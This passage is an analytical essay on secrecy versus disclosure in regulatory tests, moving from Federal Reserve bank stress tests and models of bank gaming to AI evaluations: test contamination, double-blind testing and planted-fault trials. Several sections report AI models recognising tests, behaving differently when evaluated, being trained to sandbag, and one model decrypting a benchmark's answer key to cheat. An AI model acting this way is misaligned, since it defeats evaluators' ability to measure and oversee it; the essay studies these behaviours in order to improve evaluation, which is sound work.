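Both faults could have occurred without gaming. The outdated model would have been wrong even if nobody at the two companies had read it, and a regulator can choose too mild a scenario even if it keeps the scenario secret.

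But the disclosure rules may have kept the model out of date. *A Case for Full Model, Scenario and Results Transparency* (Guynn, 2019) reports the finance professor Mark Flannery's argument that public consultation was so slow and costly that it deterred OFHEO from updating the model. Guynn, a banking lawyer, disagreed. Many people considered OFHEO a weak regulator, and Guynn thought a stronger one would have updated its model anyway.

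One failure can't settle this disagreement. If Flannery is right, though, the problem was the duty to consult before making changes. A regulator without that duty could publish its model and still update it quickly.

### Gaming and excessive caution

Leitner and Williams (2020), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, analysed what banks do when they know the regulator's model and when they don't.

1. A bank chooses between a safe investment and a risky one. It knows how the risky one would perform in a crisis.
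2. The regulator has only a rough idea of this, from the score that its own model gives the risky investment.
3. The bank always prefers the risky investment, because other people would bear some of the cost of a crisis. Society benefits from it only if it would hold its value well enough.
4. A bank with the safe investment always passes the test. A bank with the risky one passes if the score reaches a pass mark. If it fails, it has to switch to the safe investment and suffers a further loss, such as a fall in its share price.

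If the regulator reveals the score in advance, the bank makes the risky investment whenever the score is a passing one, even if the bank knows the investment would do badly in a crisis. Leitner and Williams count this as gaming.

If the regulator keeps the score secret, the bank has to estimate its chance of passing, p. It invests if pu is at least (1 − p)c, where u is its gain from passing and c is its cost of failing. Bad investments are less likely to pass, so the bank gives those up first. But if the test is hard or failure is expensive, the bank also gives up investments that would have benefited society.

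Leitner and Williams cite some evidence for this kind of caution. Research by Gissler, Oldfather and Ruffino suggests that American banks reduced mortgage lending when they were uncertain about new mortgage rules. This is only indirect evidence about stress tests, because those banks were waiting for a rule rather than facing a secret model.

### An example with 100 loan portfolios

Suppose banks are considering 100 risky loan portfolios. Half are good, and each of these is worth 4 to society. The other half are bad, and each costs society 6. A bank gains 5 from a portfolio that passes the test and loses 6 on one that fails. The regulator's model gives them these scores (all the figures are invented):

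| Portfolios | High score | Medium score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 good | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| 50 bad | 5 | 15 | 30 |

A strict test passes only portfolios with high scores. If the regulator reveals the scores, banks invest in the 30 portfolios that will pass, including five bad ones. Each of the 25 good portfolios adds 4 to the total value to society and each bad one subtracts 6, so the total is 70.

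If the strict test is secret, a good portfolio has a 50% chance of passing. A bank that gains 5 if it passes and loses 6 if it fails needs about a 55% chance of passing to break even, so no bank invests and society gains nothing.

Now suppose the regulator makes the test easier by passing medium scores too, but still keeps the scores secret. A good portfolio has a 90% chance of passing and a bad one has a 40% chance. Banks therefore invest in all the good portfolios and none of the bad ones. Forty-five pass, and they are worth 180 to society.

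Leitner and Williams proved that this holds more generally. If the regulator can choose the best pass mark for each policy, complete secrecy is always better than complete disclosure, because secrecy discourages gaming and an easier test keeps banks from being too cautious. If the regulator can't change the pass mark, disclosure is better whenever secrecy would make banks overcautious enough, as it did with the strict test.

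### Partial disclosure

The regulator can also reveal part of what it knows. Under a cutoff rule, it tells a bank only whether the bank's score is above or below a certain level.

Suppose the regulator must use the strict test but warns banks when their score is low. A bank with a good portfolio and no warning now has about a 56% chance of passing (25 in 45), which is just enough for it to invest. A bank with a bad portfolio and no warning has only a 25% chance, so it does not invest. Total value rises from 0 to 100.

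A different kind of cutoff is useful when banks have less to lose. If a bank loses 3 instead of 6 by failing, it will invest when its chance of passing is at least 37.5%. Under the easier secret test, banks then invest even with bad portfolios, and 20 of these pass. The regulator can deter most of them by telling banks when their score is high. A bank with a bad portfolio that isn't told this has only a 33% chance of passing, so it doesn't invest. The five bad portfolios with high scores still pass.

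| Pass mark | What the bank learns in advance | Value to society if failure costs the bank 6 | Value if failure costs it 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Its exact score | 70 | 70 |
| Strict | Nothing | 0 | 100 |
| Strict | Whether its score is low | 100 | 100 |
| Easier | Its exact score | 60 | 60 |
| Easier | Nothing | 180 | 60 |
| Easier | Whether its score is high | 150 | 150 |

So the easier secret test is best when failure costs 6, and the easier test with partial disclosure is best when it costs 3. Lazear's argument for announcing speed traps also applied when the expected penalty was too small to deter people. Leitner and Williams found that partial disclosure is more useful if banks are strongly drawn to risky investments, if even the worst investment does limited harm, or if a little information changes banks' behaviour a lot. In some cases, a more complicated disclosure rule does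 better than a cutoff.

These policies require a regulator that keeps its promises. To keep banks careful, it must sometimes fail an investment that it thinks is good, and it will be tempted to make an exception. If it can't make credible promises, it may have to choose between revealing everything and revealing nothing.

The result also changes when banks differ enough from one another: Leitner and Williams showed that full disclosure is then better than secrecy. If the regulator has to use the same pass mark for every bank, a mark that is easy enough for a cautious bank will be too easy for a reckless one. The Federal Reserve tests trading banks, commercial banks and custody banks, which look after investors' assets, so this exception could matter in practice.

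### The Federal Reserve opens its models

After the 2008 crisis, Congress required the Federal Reserve (the Fed) to test the largest American banks. The Fed's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) describes a system of 21 component models that project a bank's income, losses and capital over nine quarters.

Since 2020, the stress test result has set each bank's stress capital buffer, which the bank must hold on top of the minimum for every bank. Suppose a bank's capital falls from 12% to 9% of its risk-weighted assets at the worst point of the imagined recession, and the bank plans a year of dividends worth 0.5% of those assets. Its buffer is then 3.5%.

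At first, the Fed published only a broad description of its models. Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, defended this in a 2016 speech, arguing that if banks knew the models, they could "take risks in areas not well-captured by the stress test". Banks complained that they could prepare as well as possible and still fail unexpectedly.

The Federal Reserve (2019) compromised by releasing more about its models, including some equations and the losses the models projected on hypothetical loan portfolios. According to its notice of the change, some of those it consulted wanted more detail, while others warned that banks could reverse-engineer the test. Leitner and Williams suggested that releasing even the hypothetical portfolios could lead banks to buy similar assets, which might then lose value together.

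The 2020 buffer strengthened the banks' case, because a model they couldn't fully inspect now set a legal requirement. Some banks and industry groups told the US Government Accountability Office that they wanted more information and worried about how little time they had to meet new requirements (GAO (2024)). In December 2024, the Fed announced that it would open the models to public comment, citing changes in administrative law (Federal Reserve, *Due to evolving legal landscape & changes in the framework* (2024)). Banking groups sued the Fed that month.

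In October 2025, the Fed's board voted 6–1 to propose publishing its models for the first time, as GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models* reported. It released the equations, variables and coefficients with the proposal. Under the proposal, the Fed would publish the full models each year, invite comments on the scenarios and any major model changes, and reply to substantive comments before making those changes.

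Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, argued for the proposal on grounds of due process. "Regulated firms should be subject to clearly articulated and transparent rules," she said, according to regreport.info's *Fed opens stress tests to public comment, citing need for transparency* (2025). The Fed also expected that outsiders would help it improve the models, and that banks would plan better once they understood how a new line of business would affect their buffer.

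The proposal used timing to limit gaming. The Fed would test banks' balance sheets as of 30 September instead of 31 December, so the books would be closed before it published the scenarios for comment. For banks with large trading businesses, it would also pick the date of a simulated market shock from a one-year period instead of a five-month one. A bank that wanted to look safe on that date would have to look safe for longer. Counties, by contrast, could see from the EPA's published calendar exactly which days to keep their air clean. But careful timing can't stop a bank from studying a published model and then buying assets to hold for years.

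### Barr's dissent

Governor Michael Barr cast the only vote against the proposal. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, warned that banks would move into assets whose risk the models underestimated, or make temporary changes to look safer during the test. He said banks might also spend less on their own risk models and all rely on the Fed's, in which case nobody would notice the risks those models missed. He also said the Fed admitted in the proposal that gaming would increase but didn't estimate the resulting loss of capital.

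The proposal also limited the scenarios. For example, economic output in the euro area, Britain and Japan would fall 7.5% below its expected level, though the Fed could choose any figure from 5% to 10%. Barr thought such limits would make the test easier to game and less useful for finding unusual risks.

Public comments might not improve the models evenly. Banks have an incentive to report errors that raise their capital requirements, but not errors that lower them. Academics and investors can point out errors that favor the banks, but they have less money at stake. Barr feared that these lopsided comments would gradually weaken the requirements.

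Barr calculated that the proposed models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised banks' projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. That increase comes from changes the Fed made to the models when it published them, so it isn't an estimate of gaming. The Fed said changes to its revenue model would largely offset the increase. Barr doubted the offset would last, because the new revenue model relied on banks' own estimates, which they could make more optimistic.

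Barr proposed instead that the Fed stop using the test to set capital levels, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025). The Fed could then change the test without changing banks' legal requirements. The Bank Policy Institute, one of the groups that had sued, replied that this would abandon the Fed's commitment to transparency, Banking Dive reported.

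Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, had objected in July 2025 to a related plan to average each bank's results over two years. The plan would give banks more certainty about their buffers, and Warren said, "Certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide." This is a good argument for not telling banks in advance what hypothetical recession they will be tested against, but it is less persuasive as a reason to hide the formula that turns their losses into a legal requirement.

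### The final rules of September 2026

The Fed voted in February 2026 to leave banks' buffers unchanged until 2027. Bowman said that waiting for public comments would let the Fed correct any faults in its models before changing the buffers, according to Mondo Visione's *Federal Reserve Board finalizes hypothetical scenarios for its annual stress tests* (2026). Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, said the buffers would no longer reflect banks' current risks, which he considered an example of the stagnation that consultation would cause.

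Guynn had predicted that the Fed, as a strong regulator, would keep its test up to date despite public consultation. The freeze is some evidence against that, but a one-year pause while the Fed sets up a new process is much less serious than OFHEO's failure to update its model at all.

The Fed still ran the 2026 test. Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that banks' total capital fell by less than in any test since 2020. That could mean the banks were stronger, but Barr had described the proposed scenario as one of the milder ones, and the Fed adopted it with few changes.

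On 30 September 2026, the Fed voted six to one to approve the reforms, which include inviting public comment on scenarios and models each year and averaging results over two years (Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Barr again voted against. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article by Bao (鲍) for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the final rules largely matched the proposals. The Fed expected the rules to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing the overall level. Averaging will begin in 2028, so that it uses only results from models that have been through public comment.

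The Fed kept some uncertainty for banks with large trading businesses. They will face two simulated market shocks each year, and the Fed will use whichever causes the larger loss. The Fed also asked for comments on how to improve its model of banks' non-interest income, part of the revenue model that Barr had criticised.

Bao also quotes Christopher Appel, a former Fed official at the campaign group Better Markets, who wanted the Fed to use stress tests to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions rather than to set capital requirements. That is close to Barr's alternative. It is too early to measure how much banks will game the published models, because they have had the full details only since October 2025.

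### Gaming or compliance

Guynn argued that much of what regulators call gaming is just compliance. If the speed limit is 75 miles an hour and drivers travel at 74.9, they are obeying the law, even though they have adjusted their speed to the limit.

The comparison is only partly right, because a speed limit restricts speed itself. A stress test is meant to make sure that a bank would survive a crisis, and the projected loss is only an estimate of the risk that it wouldn't. So whether a bank that lowers its projected loss is complying or gaming the test depends on whether its actual risk falls too.

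Suppose a bank's own model and the Fed's both project that its loans would lose $50 million in a crisis. If the bank replaces them with loans that would lose $20 million under both models, it is complying with the test by becoming safer. If it instead buys loans that would lose $30 million under the Fed's model but $80 million under its own, more accurate model, it is gaming the test, because it has reduced its capital requirement while taking more risk.

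Guynn thought a rational bank wouldn't make the second trade. If its risk officers trusted their own model, they would follow whichever model was more cautious, so publishing the Fed's model could only push the bank towards safer assets. Leitner and Williams assumed instead that the bank knows the investment is bad but wants it anyway, because it keeps the profits in good years and others bear part of the losses in a crisis. Guynn's argument is convincing only for a bank that would bear most of its own losses, and the financial crisis is a reason to doubt that large banks always would.

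Guynn accepted that some gaming was possible, but proposed banning specific forms of it and penalising banks that broke the ban. This could work against a bank that buys protection against losses just before the test date and sells it just after, because the Fed could see both trades. It would be much harder to prove that a bank had bought certain loans because the model underestimated their risk. The Fed would first have to notice the error in its model, and then it could simply correct the model.

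Guynn accepted secrecy in one case. The Fed could withhold the details of the market shock until after the test date, because the shock tests whether a bank can survive a surprise. Otherwise, Guynn's main concern was accountability. Voters can't remove Fed officials, so the public needs to see how those officials reach decisions that bind private companies. This argument would still hold if disclosure led to some gaming of the tests, but the benefits would have to outweigh the extra risk.

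### Secret thresholds for AI models

A bank's stress-test result changes its legal obligations, while many AI evaluations only inform a developer. The fair-notice argument is strongest where a hidden score restricts a company. If a developer is free to ignore AISI's private findings, it faces no hidden legal requirement to object to.

Leitner and Williams's argument for secrecy is weaker for such tests, too. As in the speed-trap model, secrecy makes a bank careful only because failing has bad consequences for the bank. An evaluator whose results have no consequences may still need secret questions to keep its scores accurate, but the secrecy won't make developers more careful.

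The unpublished US threshold for covered AI models lies between these cases, because review is voluntary but can delay a release. Developers can ask whether a model is covered, which limits the excessive caution a hidden threshold might cause. But a developer that could ask about several versions of a model might work out roughly where the threshold is and release a version just below it.

If the developer made the model worse at attacking computers in general, it has reduced the danger and is complying. The developer is gaming the threshold if the model fails the government's tasks but can still carry out similar attacks elsewhere.

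The advice to make a secret test easier also needs care, because a dangerous AI model could do far more harm than a bad loan. Suppose each bad portfolio in the earlier example cost society 60 instead of 6. If failure cost the bank 3, the easier test with partial disclosure would produce a loss of 120, because five bad portfolios would pass. The strict secret test would still be worth 100, even though it would keep out half the good portfolios. When the potential harm is this large, a regulator has more reason to accept some excessive caution.

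Developers may also know less about their products than banks do. Secrecy helped in the example because banks could tell good portfolios from bad ones and chose not to invest in the bad ones. A bank that couldn't tell them apart would have a 65% chance of passing the easier secret test with any portfolio, so it would invest in all of them. Twenty bad ones would pass, the same number as if the regulator had revealed the scores. A hidden AI threshold will do little to deter a developer that hasn't found the danger in its own model, though the model may still fail the test. Secrecy would have the effect that Leitner and Williams describe only if developers tested their own models thoroughly.

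A binding AI threshold could also go out of date much faster than a bank's buffer. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length would grow almost sixfold during a one-year freeze like the Fed's. A government could consult the public on the general rule, such as which kinds of attack should trigger a review, and let its evaluators update the tests and scores without a new consultation.

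## Showing competence while keeping AI test questions secret

An evaluator that keeps its questions secret, so that models can't learn the answers, needs some other way to show that its tests are good.

### How published tests lose their value

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of contamination in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* by training small language models on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. Up to about 10 copies made little difference to the scores, but around 100 copies raised them close to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the contaminated models did no better than clean ones, because they had memorised the solutions without learning the mathematics.

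The largest of these models had 344 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), far fewer than a leading model. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, but extra training on fresh text weakened the effect. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how many copies would spoil a leading model's score.

Contamination can also make a weaker model rank above a stronger one. In an experiment in *CoEval* (2026), a tiny model memorised 200 public science questions and then got all of them right, while OpenAI's GPT-4o mini got 84.5%. On 100 new questions, GPT-4o mini scored 81% and the tiny model 74%.

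There is plenty of evidence that commercial models have seen public tests. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong signs of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), researchers hid answer options and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to guess them. All three guessed correctly far more often on established public tests than on newly written questions.

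The best-known test compromised by exposure of its questions is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that developers widely used to report progress. OpenAI created it in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. In one case, Gemini did this when given only the task's ID.

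The test also had faulty grading. Engineers examined 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model had often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Many of the automated checks rejected correct solutions. A model that had seen the original fix could still pass these checks, so contamination and bad grading made each other worse.

Evaluators can't rely on detecting contamination afterwards. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no detection method reliable across all types of contamination and stages of training.

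### Models that recognise a test

Keeping a test secret doesn't stop a model from recognising it as a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to identify which of 746 transcripts came from tests (413) and which from real use (333). The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

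The researchers asked the models directly, so these scores are probably higher than the models would achieve unprompted. The choice of transcripts also affects the result. Which model had written the replies accounted for about 11% of the variation in how test-like the real conversations seemed.

Models don't always mention that they have recognised a test, so an evaluator that reads only their answers could easily miss it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied the internal activity of six open models. In every model, a simple statistical probe could tell test prompts from ordinary ones, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness of being tested.

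The evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is mixed. Heidari and colleagues cite one study in which stated awareness had little effect on open models, and another in which it made the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes behaved worse when researchers suppressed its awareness. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

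Evaluators can sometimes correct for a model's awareness that it is being tested. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* (Hua, 2026) describes a model trained to write code differently during tests. Altering the model's internal activity made it write code as it would in ordinary use. This requires access to the model's internals, which evaluators often lack.

### Leaked questions and leaked descriptions

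An evaluator deciding what to publish needs to know whether publishing a description of a test does as much damage as publishing its questions. There is strong evidence that leaked questions inflate scores, since controlled experiments show the effect and leading models can reproduce real test material.

There is less evidence about the effect of test descriptions. Heidari and colleagues cite an experiment in which Deckenbach and colleagues trained models on invented documents about how evaluations are designed. The models then scored better on safety tests, and their output did not mention being tested. This suggests that descriptions alone can distort results, though training on many such documents is much heavier exposure than one web page among billions.

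During ordinary testing on BrowseComp, a public test of 1,266 difficult web searches, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find an answer honestly, then worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answer key. It did this twice and tried unsuccessfully 16 other times. Knowing that the test existed helped the model cheat, but it could do so only because it had access to the encrypted answers.

Neither result shows harm from publishing a short summary of a test, such as its subjects and number of questions. Sample transcripts and detailed descriptions of the test environment are riskier because they can help a model recognize the test, much as Volkswagen's software recognized tests by their fixed driving pattern.

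### NIST's sealed data

In July 2026, NIST launched the sealed testbed it had been planning, the AI Technology Evaluation. According to NIST (2026), outside organisations supply unpublished datasets and tasks, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests itself. It promises that nobody will use the data for training, and it plans to publish each model's name, score and margin of error.

The programme began with results from only one model on three tests. According to NIST's *FAQs*, these cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics data and events in videos. NIST hopes to expand the programme to hundreds of tests and to handle sensitive but unclassified data. The first three tests show little about whether the government can find dangerous abilities.

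Sealed data gives anyone who trusts NIST good reason to believe that a model didn't memorise the answers, but it doesn't show outsiders that the questions are good. A developer can also inflate its score by submitting many versions of a model and advertising the best result. Suppose 20 versions would each get 70% of questions right in the long run, and the test has 100 questions. If their scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will score about 79% on average, through luck alone. Trask and colleagues cite a laboratory that tried 27 private versions on a public ranking and published the top scorer. NIST could limit the number of attempts and publish how many each developer made.

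### Double-blind testing

NIST's method requires developers to hand over their models, which they are reluctant to do with their most valuable ones. But if the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can read the evaluator's questions. Google DeepMind announced a way around this in Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure:

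1. One side rents a computer with a secure enclave, a chip that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the cloud company can't read it.
2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Both sides check that this is the software they agreed on.
3. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions. The enclave runs code only after both sides approve it.
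4. The enclave sends the results to whichever side they have agreed on, and then shuts down.

In the pilot, a non-profit called AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with questions that no model had seen before. The questions came from AILuminate, a safety test by the industry group MLCommons, and covered subjects including weapons, cyber attacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions. AISI and Anthropic had tried an earlier version in 2024, but they used only public material, so neither risked revealing secrets.

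In a working double-blind test, the evaluator can be sure that the developer hasn't read the questions, and the developer can be sure that nobody has copied the model. The public can then trust the score more, but as with sealed data, they learn nothing about the quality of the questions.

The pilot fell short of this standard in ways that Trask and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the code that ran Gemini was proprietary, so AVERI couldn't check all of it. Google's cloud hosted the enclave, and Google's services signed and verified the report on what software was running. An evaluator would therefore still have had to trust Google at several points. Both sides also have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

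The method suits fixed lists of questions better than red-teaming, where testers improvise in response to what the model does. Both sides would have to approve each new piece of code, which would slow the testers down, and legal agreements and code review were already the pilot's main bottleneck. The largest models would also need many linked enclaves, whereas the pilot needed a single graphics chip.

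### Fingerprints and retired questions

An evaluator can also use a fingerprint to prove that it didn't rewrite a test after seeing the results. Before testing, it runs the file of questions through a hash function, a standard calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes that string as the fingerprint. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the questions. When the evaluator later releases the questions, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the result matches the published string.

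Publishing a fingerprint of the test file would help in a dispute with a developer who suspected the evaluator of choosing questions to make its model fail. It is weak evidence of competence, because an evaluator can publish a fingerprint of a bad test too. A dishonest evaluator could also publish ten fingerprints and later reveal only the most flattering test, so evaluators should say in advance which evaluation each fingerprint belongs to. If the questions are short, a developer could guess them and check the guesses against the fingerprint. Adding random text to the file before fingerprinting it prevents this.

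Outsiders can judge a test's quality only when they see the questions, and an evaluator can release questions that it has stopped using. Examining a test's questions can reveal many flaws. After abandoning SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation because some checks rejected correct solutions and others accepted incomplete ones.

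The evaluator shouldn't choose which questions to release, since it could pick the best ones. Suppose it has 150 questions and publishes a separate fingerprint for each. An outsider draws 30 at random, and experts examine them. If they find no faulty questions, they can be 95% confident that fewer than one in ten of the 150 are faulty.

The released questions show developers the style of the withheld ones. *AusClinBench* (2026) published 30 questions from its test of medical knowledge and withheld 112. Models scored slightly lower on the public questions (68.3%) than on the withheld ones (72.0%). But the test was new, and the public questions may become easier as they enter training data.

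Releasing retired questions has other drawbacks. The evaluator has to write replacements, and outsiders only ever see old tests. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy questions are more likely to leak, which leaves most of a test's useful information in the hard ones. An evaluator will want to keep the hard questions secret longest, although outsiders most need to check those. Some questions about weapons will never be safe to release.

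### Trials with planted faults

A blind trial is the most direct way to measure what an evaluator misses. An independent group would plant faults in some models, leave others clean, and not tell the evaluator which are which. This would extend AISI's auditing game, which tested methods of detecting sandbagging, to the evaluator as a whole.

Researchers can already plant some kinds of fault in a model. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes writing 11 facts about a fictional world, generating many documents about them and training a model on the documents until it added a particular marker to its answers. *CleanScore* (2026) deliberately contaminated four models by training them on 100 public test questions, to test how well its audit worked.

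Suppose an evaluator finds 18 of 20 planted faults. Its detection rate in the trial is 90%, but because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 70% to 97% (using the Wilson interval, a standard formula). If it found 180 of 200, the interval would narrow to between 85% and 93%.

The reader in the earlier example put the chance of danger at 10% before the test. If the evaluator finds nothing, the reader should lower that estimate to about 0.3% if the true detection rate is 97%, but only to about 3% if it is 70%.

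The evaluator must also publish how many clean models it wrongly flagged, because it could find all 20 faults by flagging every model. It should also set its pass mark before the trial. *AusClinBench* set a pass mark of 90% in advance for the models it tested. It reaches a verdict if the whole confidence interval lies above or below that mark, and otherwise its plan calls for more questions. By the same rule, an evaluator that had promised to find 80% of faults couldn't yet say whether it had succeeded, because 80% falls inside its confidence interval of 70% to 97%.

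A trial can convince developers, legislators and the public if they trust the group that ran it. But the interval accounts only for sampling error. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, and an evaluator that is good at finding backdoors may be bad at finding biological knowledge. The trial also needs repeating as models change, and models with dangerous planted abilities need careful security.

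### Nuclear inspectors' published detection goals

An evaluator can publish a detection limit, meaning a size of fault and the probability of finding it, without revealing its test questions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, has published goals of this kind for decades. Its "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb, is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Its inspection plans have used detection probabilities of 90% where it wants high assurance and 20% where it accepts low assurance.

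Suppose a store has 100 sealed containers, each with 2 kg of plutonium. A state would have to empty four of them to divert 8 kg. Inspectors who open 44 containers at random have about a 91% chance of finding at least one empty one. If they open six, the chance is about 22%. The state can know all these figures without knowing which containers the inspectors will open.

An AI evaluator could do something similar with safeguards. Suppose a model's safeguards fail on 1% of harmful requests of a certain type. An evaluator that sends 300 independent, representative requests has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. It can publish the 1% and the 95% and keep the requests secret. A planted-fault trial would then check whether the calculation holds in practice. The results might look like this (the trial is invented):

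| Share of harmful requests on which the safeguards fail | Planted faults found | 95% confidence interval for the detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 of 20 | 84% to 100% |
| 1% | 18 of 20 | 70% to 97% |
| 0.1% | 5 of 20 | 11% to 47% |

The evaluator could report that it usually finds failures affecting at least 1% of requests and often misses rarer ones.

The comparison is limited because inspectors can weigh plutonium, while AI evaluators have no agreed unit for how dangerous a model is. A 0.1% failure rate might be harmless if the failures are rude jokes, but disastrous if they are weapons instructions, because anyone can make the same request a thousand times. Even the nuclear figures are open to dispute, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium, but publishing a figure at least lets critics argue that it is too high.

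### Review behind closed doors

Outside reviewers with security clearance could examine the questions, raw results and serious gaps that an evaluator can't publish. A national auditor, such as the UK's National Audit Office or the US Government Accountability Office, might organise the reviews. Both already examine government programmes for their legislatures, though they would need to hire or borrow AI specialists.

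Such a review can assure legislators and ministers that the evaluator is competent, and it can assure the public as far as they trust the reviewers. It fails if the evaluator picks friendly reviewers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes that a federal body accredit the auditors of AI companies and assign them to audits, so that companies can't choose their own. The same rule would make sense for reviewers of a government evaluator.

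Suitable reviewers may be scarce, because few people have a clearance, the right skills and no ties to the evaluator or the developers. Their verdict may also be too vague to use. Readers would learn less from being told that testing is "adequate" than from the number of planted faults the evaluator found, so the reviewers could run the blind trial themselves and publish that number.

### Declaring assumptions

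Even an accurate detection rate depends on assumptions about what counts as a fault and how to look for it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, proposed that developers who use evaluations to argue that a model is safe should publish and defend these assumptions. Three apply to existing models:

1. The evaluators have considered all the relevant ways the model could cause harm.
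2. A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real dangerous tasks.
3. The evaluators got the model to show its full abilities.

Predictions about future models require more assumptions, for example that warning signs will appear early enough for evaluators to catch them. Under the proposal, outside experts would review the reasons for each assumption. Regulators could halt development if the tests revealed unacceptable danger or if the reasons were inadequate. Developers could withhold details that would alert malicious people to new threats.

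Barnett and Thiergart concede that nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions, especially for models that might cause harm without being instructed to. Taken literally, their rule could stop much of today's AI development. People who reject that outcome can still accept the disclosure requirement, which would also suit government evaluators. AISI did something similar when it warned that its simulated network had no defenders.

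Evaluators' own work shows why this is needed. In 2025, AISI researchers found that many tests of "scheming", in which a model secretly does things its developers don't want, lacked hypotheses and control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. Since then, they have been writing down their hypotheses before designing experiments. Less obvious assumptions can also matter. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) notes that 21.1% of benchmarks require answers in a particular format, so a model that has the ability being tested may still lose marks for formatting.

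Declared assumptions are most useful to outside experts, who can argue about whether each one is true. The assumptions prove little on their own, since an evaluator can list them honestly and still run a poor test.

### Does a published limit help developers hide faults?

Developers might treat a published detection limit as permission for any failure rate below it. In the example, a developer would learn that the evaluator often misses safeguard failures that occur on 0.1% of requests.

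But an evaluator that often misses a fault can still deter a developer from neglecting it. In the earlier examples, a developer saved 2 by neglecting a risk and lost 10 if caught, so a 20% chance of discovery was enough to deter it. The evaluator found 25% of the smallest faults, just above that level, although the confidence interval leaves room for doubt. If the developer lost only 4 when caught, deterrence would require a 50% chance of discovery. The evaluator would then find too few of the smallest faults to deter the developer from neglecting them, but it would still find enough of the 1% faults, because even the low end of their confidence interval is 70%.

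A developer also has to know its own model well enough to exploit the limit. It would need to measure a failure rate of one in 1,000 and adjust its safeguards to keep the rate there. Most developers would find it easier to fix the fault, and a developer that hasn't found the fault can't exploit the limit.

The objection is strongest when a fault below the limit could still cause a disaster. Keeping the limit secret might then deter a developer that overestimates the evaluator, but it would also lead the public to trust a clean result too much. Under the conceal-or-reveal rule, the evaluator would publish only the size of fault it reliably finds. It could add that a clean result doesn't rule out smaller faults, and give the rest of the table to cleared reviewers.
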